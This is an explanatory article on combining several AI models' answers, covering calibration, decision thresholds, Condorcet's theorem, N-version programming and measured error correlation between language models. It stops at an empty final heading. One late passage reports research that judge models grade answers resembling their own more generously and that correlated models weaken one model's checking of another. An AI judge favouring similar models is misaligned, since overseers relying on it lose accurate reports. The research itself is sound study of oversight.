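# Combining the Outputs of Several AI Models: When Agreement Justifies Higher Confidence in Science and Industry

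## What is combined, and what "higher confidence" means

Combining AI models means putting the same question to several models and merging their answers into one. Laboratories, hospitals, forecasters and factories increasingly do this, both with language models such as GPT and Claude and with specialised models that predict the weather or the strength of a material. Statisticians were already pooling forecasts in the 1960s, and machine-learning engineers have long built "ensembles" of models that vote. People mostly hope to gain reliability. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, proposes giving the same decision to several models and then either following the majority or accepting only a unanimous result.

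In an invented example, an engineer has designed an aluminium bracket and asks five AI models whether it will carry a load of 12 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car. All five answer yes, and a program combines their answers and prints "yes, 97%". Each model is a member model, and together they are a panel. The program is the aggregator, which is the rule, trained model or procedure that turns the members' outputs into one output. The engineer must now decide whether to test the bracket on a rig before sending it into production.

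How much the five yeses are worth depends, to begin with, on where they came from.

### Three kinds of panel

The simplest panel is one model asked several times. A language model picks each fragment of text at random from the likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same question. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes self-consistency, the standard way to use this variation, which is to sample several chains of reasoning from one model and keep the most common answer. The premise is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used five instances of GPT-4 as a "Council of AIs" and tested it on 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

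Resampling a model averages out random variation in its answers but leaves its biases in place. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority of five samples is then wrong about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 samples about 98%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives the general result that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only make that answer look more certain. Researchers call the extreme case a self-consistent error. In the version that *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) recounts, they drew fifteen samples per question and looked for questions on which all fifteen gave the same wrong answer.

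Engineers can also train the same design several times. Each copy starts from different random initial settings and usually receives its training data in a different order, and the number that fixes these choices is called the seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) quotes typical recipes from language research, one with five networks and one with eight, that differ only in their seed. The copies make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them helps. In experiments with small language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that changing only the initial settings, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit. But the copies share any gaps in their training data, so if the bracket's alloy never appeared there, none of them was trained on it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs across five model sizes,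 varying only the seed at each size, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from some outlier runs.

Most people who hear "several AI models" probably picture models from different developers. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a product that combines such models, Model Council, in February 2026. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends every query to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model writes one answer from the three. Models from different developers can differ in architecture, data and fine-tuning, which matters more than a different random seed. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from a different random seed alone to a different dataset. The more their training differed, the more often one model was right where the other was wrong.

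For language models, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) gives a rough idea of the distances. It measured how close in meaning answers to open-ended prompts were, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.657 for answers from different people. Switching models therefore brings more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person. The engineer needs to know whether the models go wrong on the same brackets, and similarity between answers is only a proxy for that. Models often do make the same errors, especially when they come from the same family. Among the 21 language-model judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, where 0 would mean no link.

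### What "independently trained" promises

Papers and product pages often describe the models in a panel as independently trained. *StackingNet* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a set of language models and image-reading models that it treats as black boxes. The technical meaning of the phrase is much narrower than it sounds, and it does not guarantee that the models' mistakes are unrelated.

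*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training began from separate random initial weights (weights are the numbers that training adjusts). Under this definition, two models count as independent even if they learned from identical data, or if one learned from the other's outputs, a procedure called distillation. Separate initial weights do not ensure that the models' errors are statistically independent. That is a much stronger condition, which requires that learning one model is wrong on a case does not change the chance that the other is wrong. If two models each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, they err together on 1% of cases.

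*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists the main reasons to expect overlap: developers use the same large collections of web text, such as Common Crawl, build on similar architectures, train for the same objective (predicting the next piece of text), and fine-tune in overlapping ways.

The narrow promise is still useful because it rules out a panel in which one member is a reworked copy of another. Zhu and colleagues built statistical tests to detect such copies. The tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with published weights. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. A buyer who put both on a panel would pay for two models but get something closer to one opinion. However, the tests require access to the weights, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not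 publish.

### Three questions behind "higher confidence"

Someone who calls the panel's answer more trustworthy could be making any of three claims. The first is that the combined answer is right more often than the best member's answer. The second is that the stated probabilities are accurate, so that about 97% of all the cases marked 97% turn out to be true. The third is that this particular bracket will hold, because all five models agree about it. People routinely offer evidence for one of these claims as if it also proved the others.

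A combination's accuracy should be compared with that of its best member. The average member is easy to beat, but nobody who knew which model was best would consult the average one. Li and colleagues put eight sets of classification questions to ten language models, and a simple vote scored below the best single model on seven of the eight. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the vote reached 54.6% and the best model 59.5%. This can happen when several weak models outvote a strong one. How much accuracy suffers depends on the method used to combine the answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small language models on 1,560 questions. A majority vote was right 63.0% of the time, against 75.0% for the best member, while a method that weighted the models and used each one's full spread of answers reached 76.9%.

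That panel, with that aggregator, passes the accuracy test by a modest margin but fails badly on probability. The confidence that the method attached to its answers averaged 99.1%, about 22 percentage points above the share it got right, and Rozza and colleagues say the figure needs recalibrating before anyone uses it as a confidence score.

Agreement cannot directly prove anything about the single bracket. The engineer can at most find out how often answers with this much agreement were right on similar questions in the past. On the medical exam, the five GPT-4 instances gave the same answer to 261 questions before any discussion, and 254 of those answers (97%) were correct. That is a good record for one model on multiple-choice medical questions, but there is no reason to suppose that it carries over to questions about aluminium. In all twelve settings that *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*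 (2026) examined, a model's agreement with itself predicted correctness only weakly.

### Scoring probabilities: a ten-case example

The classic definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. The statistician Philip Dawid wrote in 1982 that a forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability they state, it rains on about that fraction of the days on which they state it (cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines two numbers commonly used to check forecasts.

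The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all cases, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The calculation groups cases into bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width. It then finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction of cases that came true. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

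Suppose, in another invented example, that ten brackets go onto the rig. Four of brackets 1 to 5 hold, and one of brackets 6 to 10 holds. Three forecasters had estimated beforehand how likely each bracket was to hold.

| Forecaster | Brackets 1–5 (4 held) | Brackets 6–10 (1 held) | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 0.160 | 0 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
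| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.196 | 0.19 |

The moderate forecaster's Brier score is 1.60 / 10 = 0.16. Of the five brackets given an 80% chance of holding, the four that held add (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the one that broke adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 0.80. The five given a 20% chance mirror these and add another 0.80. The ECE is zero because the forecasts match the observed rates, with four out of five holding in the first group and one out of five in the second.

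The base-rate forecaster also has a perfect ECE, although it uses no information about individual brackets. Half of the ten held, so predicting 50% every time is exactly calibrated. But that forecast doesn't help an engineer who must pick which brackets to trust. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore sets two criteria for a confidence signal: it should match how often the answers are correct, and it should separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score depends on both, so the base-rate forecaster comes last on it.

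The overconfident forecaster separates the brackets as well as the moderate one. If we read the forecasts as plain yes or no, both sets are right eight times out of ten, so accuracy alone could not tell them apart. The overconfident forecaster has by far the worst ECE, yet its Brier score is better than that of the base rate. Peng and colleagues warn that a lower ECE does not have to mean a lower Brier score.

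Ten cases can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to establish calibration. Even if each bracket had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, exactly four out of five would hold only about 41% of the time. Checking calibration takes many more cases, and these should be held out, meaning that their answers are known but nobody used them to train the models or fit the aggregator.

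A model's confidence can also be unreliable before its output is combined with any others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text. Later training by reinforcement learning can make a model less well calibrated.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 97% is enough depends on what the engineer stands to gain and lose. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the answer is right and *C* the cost of acting when it is wrong, both compared with not acting. If the answer is right with probability *p*, acting brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is positive only when

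*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, any confidence above 50% is enough. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%.

Ratios like that can easily arise, because the alternative to acting is often a test. Suppose testing a bracket on the rig costs 2,000 euros, and a bracket that fails in service costs 198,000 euros more than testing it would have. Skipping the test saves 2,000 euros when the models are right, so *C* is 99 times *B*, and at 97% it is better to test the bracket.

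Doctors have had the same rule for about fifty years. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease above which treating is better than waiting. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give this threshold as 1/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the harm of wrongly withholding treatment divided by the harm of wrongly treating. Replacing *r* with *B*/*C* gives the formula above. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the same rule for tests of AI models, in which a model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is nine points when *t* is 90%.

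The harms of two different mistakes are often hard to measure in the same units, so Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability and working out how much worse one mistake would have to be than the other to justify acting. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, which they judge it is not. The engineer can do the same with the bracket. At 97%, going ahead without a test is reasonable only if a failure would cost less than about 32 times what skipping the test saves.

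All of this assumes that predictions made with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. The overconfident forecaster in the table would clear a 99% threshold on five brackets, and one of the five would break. The panel's average confidence in Rozza and colleagues' experiment would also clear that threshold, although the panel was wrong on almost a quarter of its questions.

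## How much evidence a set of agreeing models carries

Suppose each of the engineer's five models correctly classifies 80% of sound brackets and 80% of weak ones, and that half of all brackets hold. A model is then four times as likely to answer yes for a bracket that will hold as for one that will break, so a single yes moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. If the models' errors are independent, each further yes multiplies the odds by four. Five yeses bring the odds to 4⁵:1, or 1,024:1. That is a probability of 99.9%, which is above the 99% threshold for skipping the rig test.

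Multiplying the evidence from each model is valid only if the models' errors are independent. If they aren't, five yeses can provide much less evidence than multiplying would give, and in some panels a sixth or seventh yes lowers the odds that yes is correct.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is above 50%, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If *p* is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

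Adding voters two at a time shows why. Two new voters can change the result only if the old majority led by a single vote and both of them oppose it. With a one-vote lead, the old votes cancel out except for one deciding vote. The new voters correct a wrong decision if the deciding vote was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They overturn a correct decision if the deciding vote was right and both of them are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger whenever *p* is above one half.

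If five independent models are each right on 80% of cases, exactly three are right on 20.5% of cases, four on 41.0% and all five on 32.8%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time. All five are wrong on 0.03% of cases, so a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time.

Models' errors can be correlated even when the models are kept apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who never influence one another can still err together because something else influences them all. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, this common cause is the evidence everyone sees. The engineer's five models all read the same drawing. If it names the wrong alloy, all five start from the wrong strength, and adding a hundred more models that read it would not help.

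Treating votes as independent once the voters' shared circumstances are fixed does not repair the theorem, because some circumstances are misleading and make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore favours a version that assumes only that such circumstances are less common than those that make each voter more likely to be right. Larger groups are still more accurate in that version, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which each is equally likely to be right or wrong.

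### Five models that sometimes fail together

The panel could instead have one shared weakness, with all five models wrong on the same 5% of brackets, perhaps because none of them learned about a particular alloy. On the other 95%, their errors are independent and each model is right 84.2% of the time, which keeps each at 80% overall. Someone who tested the models one by one would see no difference from the independent panel.

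The majority's accuracy falls only slightly, from 94.2% to 92.1% of all brackets, because it is still right on 97% of those outside the weak spot. Unanimous answers become much less reliable. All five models are right on 0.95 × 0.842⁵, or 40.2%, of brackets, and all five are wrong on 5.0%, so a unanimous answer is right only 89% of the time. The odds that it is right have dropped from 1,024 to 1 to about 8 to 1, so the engineer should test the bracket.

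Larger panels of the same kind do worse still.

| Models in the panel | Unanimous answer right, independent errors | Unanimous answer right, 5% shared failures | How often the panel with shared failures is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 91% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 77% | 22% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 38% | 8% |

Each added model makes it less likely that the whole panel is right. Twenty models that are each right 84.2% of the time all choose the right bracket on only about 3% of cases. The shared failure still occurs on 5% of cases, and it always makes the models unanimous. With eighteen or more models, a unanimous answer is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though the majority's overall accuracy keeps rising towards 95%.

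A single dissenting vote is reassuring in such a panel. When four of the five models agree and one disagrees, the four are right 99.3% of the time, because the disagreement rules out the shared failure. That figure assumes that the shared failure always affects every model. A real weakness might affect only four of the five, and then a four-to-one vote would also be suspect.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the same effect for repeated measurements. In one example, archaeologists find a Roman pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so they repeat it. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after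 five positive results in a row. After twenty, it is down to about 62%, because contamination has become a likely explanation for getting only positive results.

Gunn and colleagues' second example is the police line-up. They took error rates from an experiment in which witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time, and assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a Talmudic rule that the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty.

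The failure rates in these examples are assumptions, and the outcome also depends on how a failure affects the results. A contaminated pot gives the same test result whatever its origin, so confidence falls back to 50%. In the five-model panel, a shared failure always produces the wrong answer, so confidence in a unanimous answer falls towards zero as the panel grows. If a failed test still provides a little information, confidence first falls and then recovers as results accumulate.

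The reversal is smaller when some questions are easy. Suppose 30% of brackets are easy enough that every model is right, and every model is wrong on another 5%. On the remaining 65%, the models' errors are independent and each model is right 76.9% of the time, which again makes its overall accuracy 80%. A unanimous answer is now right 90% of the time with five models and 86% with twenty. Adding models beyond twenty barely lowers the accuracy, because the easy brackets still outnumber the shared failures by six to one.

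Real data look more like this second panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51, so their unanimous answers were right on 290 of 319 items, or 90.9%. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of that quality would reach 99.99%.

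The 90.9% is an average over easy and hard items. An engineer who asks the panel only about brackets that look difficult has removed most of the easy ones, and should expect unanimity to be weaker evidence than it is on average.

### Errors that two models share

The all-or-nothing weak spot is a convenient invention. With just two models, a general formula gives the rate of joint errors. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two error rates. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on *p*₁*p*₂ of cases. The difference between the actual joint error rate and this product is the covariance of the errors. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two errors, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), gives their correlation *r*. Rearranging,

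joint error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so their joint error never exceeds the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to two models that judge the same claims, with one wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases. At worst, both are wrong on 5%, ten times as many.

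The range matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question give the same answer. If their errors are independent, the second model disagrees with 90% of the better model's errors and so exposes them. At a correlation of 0.34, the figure quoted earlier for language-model judges from different families, both models are wrong on 2.7% of questions, and the check exposes only about 46% of the better model's errors.

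A less similar checker is not always better. Suppose the engineer replaces the model that errs on 10% of cases with one that errs on 20%, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the better model. The joint error is still 2.7%, because the new model's lower accuracy offsets the gain in diversity.

Correlations are also hard to compare when error rates differ. If one model errs on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.69, even when the worse model repeats every mistake of the better one. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow.

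### The effective number of votes

For more than two models, a common summary is the effective number of votes. Kohli takes it from survey statistics, where researchers use it when people in a sample resemble one another. It rests on how much an average fluctuates. The average of *k* independent votes has 1/*k* of the variance of a single vote. If each pair of votes has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of a single vote. A panel of *k* models therefore averages out errors only as well as

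*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent voters would. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and never passes it. At a correlation of 0.34, five models are worth 2.1 votes and an unlimited number of them 2.9. At 0.53, the figure quoted earlier for judges within one family, five models are worth 1.6 votes and the ceiling is 1.9. Kohli's nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.39, came to 2.2.

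The effective number of votes is useful for deciding whether to pay for a sixth model, but it does not measure how often the panel is right. In the five-model panel with the shared weak spot, the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.21, which makes the five models worth 2.7 independent votes. Yet their majority is right 92.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority of three independent models. Going from five to twenty such models raises the effective number of votes to 4.0 but lowers the accuracy of a unanimous answer from 89% to 38%.

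### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs to one specification and the programs vote on every output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. Writing *N* programs costs about *N* times as much as writing one, so interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have begun experimenting with it again.

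Working at NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why such programs fail together even if the teams never communicate. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the fraction of them whose program would fail on it, so that *θ* measures how hard the input is. Now pick two programmers at random. The chance that both of their programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

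joint error = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second term is a variance, which is never negative, so it can only add to the first, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

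Suppose that a tenth of the engineer's brackets are hard, and that every model has a 55% chance of error on those and a 5% chance on the rest. Each model's average error rate is then 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. If their errors were independent, two models would both err on 1% of brackets. They actually both err on 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%. This is a correlation of 0.25, caused entirely by differences in difficulty, with no shared training data.

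Voting helps less than expected on such a mixture, and after a point, adding models raises the error rate. A majority vote of three models reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.4%, and a vote of five reduces it to 6.0%, whereas five models with independent errors would reach 0.9%. With 101 models it is back up to about 8.4%. On the hard brackets, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so Condorcet's theorem works in reverse and adding models makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

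Eckhardt and Lee found both patterns in their calculations. In one case, the best number of versions was seven. In another, extra versions kept helping. In that case, no input caused more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail, and a single version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. But getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently. The difficulty levels were hypothetical, since hardly anyone had measured real ones in 1985.

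The result describes the average pair from a population, and a particular pair can do better. For example, two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. The items people disagree on are a poor guide to the items language models get wrong. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators as a proxy for difficulty and found that it accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting.

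### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

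Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Programs written far apart still failed on the same cases. One program from Irvine failed on only 97 of the million cases, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of those 97. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The correlation between their failures is only 0.20, but the highest value their failure rates allow is 0.21.

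Some of the shared faults came from the mathematics of the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when arithmetic has limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the one with more failures failed every time the other did.

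Defenders of N-version programming objected strongly, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis argued that the experiment had tested a casual process and "classroom programmers", and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. A UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance. The critics also called the task too small and the 200-case acceptance test too weak.

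Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, far less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They pointed out that the six-language study counted identical faults and, as far as they could find, never tested whether failures were independent. Programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input, as many did in Knight and Leveson's own data. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with twenty programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one used at UCLA. Its results were also inconsistent with independence, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

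This is one side's account of the dispute, but its evidence on the central point is strong. Nobody produced data in which independence passed a statistical test, and two experiments had rejected it. The critics could fairly claim that the amount of overlap may depend on the task and on how people develop the programs. Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the program they had studied.

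They also never claimed that voting was useless. In their data, groups of three programs failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the groups would have failed on about 1.5 cases in a million. Using three programs therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about seventeen, but the rate was still more than twenty times what an engineer assuming independence would have calculated.

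Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority fails in the same way, since different wrong outputs at least reveal a problem. Knight and Leveson counted both cases as failures because a flight-control program must produce an answer. The distinction matters more for AI panels, because an engineer with a test rig can pause when the models disagree and test the bracket. For that engineer, differing wrong answers do less harm than matching ones. On a yes/no question, though, models that are all wrong always agree, so there is no disagreement to alert the engineer.

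US aviation rules require critical failures to be extremely rare, and engineers work with a figure of one in a billion per hour of flight. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can establish that failures are independent at such rates. A panel of models that each err on several percent of cases is easier to study, because its joint failures are frequent enough to count.

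### Why pairs of models are not enough

The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how much evidence agreement among three or more models carries, because very different patterns of error can have exactly the same pairwise correlations. Consider two invented panels of three models, each tested on 100 yes/no questions.

| Number of questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
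| All three models right | 52 | 48 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 48 |
| Exactly two wrong | 12 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 4 |

If each panel's errors fall evenly on its three members, every model in both panels is wrong on 20 questions, and every pair is wrong together on 4. Two independent models that each err 20% of the time would err together equally often, so every pairwise correlation is zero and both panels have an effective number of votes of three. Yet the three models in panel A are never all wrong on the same question, while those in panel B are all wrong on 4% of questions, compared with 0.8% for three fully independent models.

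Panel B is better if the engineer always follows the majority, which is right on 96 questions for panel B and 88 for panel A. If the engineer acts only on unanimous answers, panel A is safer, since all 52 of its unanimous answers are right, compared with 48 out of 52 for panel B. The engineer could not have learned of either difference from the pairwise figures.

Chen (2026) proves the general statement in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and explains why it matters for choosing an aggregator. Any method that picks one of the members' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, fails when every member is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the all-wrong rate. In the five-model panel with the shared weak spot, that ceiling stays at or just below 95% no matter how many similar models are added.

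Chen also examined a standard statistical shortcut that estimates the all-wrong rate from the models' error rates and their average correlation. For a panel with this kind of weak spot, the estimate is exact with two models but falls towards zero as models are added, while the true rate stays at 5% or higher. Chen found a gap of this kind among 67 current language models on open-ended mathematics. A buyer therefore has to count the all-wrong cases directly on held-out questions, and needs many questions, because at a rate of 5% a hundred will contain only about five such cases.

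## How often separately trained models make the same mistakes

A researcher can count shared mistakes with only an answer key and several models' answers to the same questions. Public leaderboards hold both for hundreds of models. In counts published since 2025, models from different developers make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest of these counts in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm and one from HuggingFace, a site where developers share models. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two picked the same wrong option.

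| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option (average pair) | Same wrong option if picks were random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because Helm's questions have four options and most of HuggingFace's have ten. Both rates are low baselines because wrong options are rarely equally plausible, so even two models with nothing in common would probably choose the same wrong answer more often. But a shared error distorts a vote count equally, whatever its cause.

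The third dataset contained 1,800 pairings of a résumé and a job description. Twenty models rated how well each résumé fitted the job, and Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the pairings by hand. On average, the gaps between one model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with another model's gaps. This probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because both gaps are measured against the same human rating, and a human rating that is too harsh makes every model look too generous.

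*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. The weakness of this measure is that two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option legal questions to fifteen models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, about ten points better than the average model but six points worse than the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). If errors had been independent, a majority of fifteen such models would have been right about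 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

### Stronger models are more alike

When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Helm data, two average models from different companies pick the same wrong option on about 60% of the questions they both miss. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. In the HuggingFace data, the same increase in accuracy adds only about five percentage points.

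Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, assuming that errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. They would therefore agree on 65.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA divides the agreement above chance (0.147) by the maximum possible agreement above chance (0.347), which gives 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version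 uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a narrow disagreement counts for less than a confident one.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA rose with accuracy. This evidence is only partly independent of Kim and colleagues' evidence, because both used data from the HuggingFace leaderboard. The Helm results are more independent confirmation.

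Stronger models still make fewer shared mistakes in total. If two weak models both miss 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they share a mistake on 15% of all questions. If two strong models both miss 6% and give the same wrong answer on three quarters of those, they share a mistake on only 4.5%. But anyone who uses one model to check the other will fail to catch a larger fraction of the strong pair's errors.

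Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Models whose answers resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after accounting for their accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

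### A different developer is a weak safeguard

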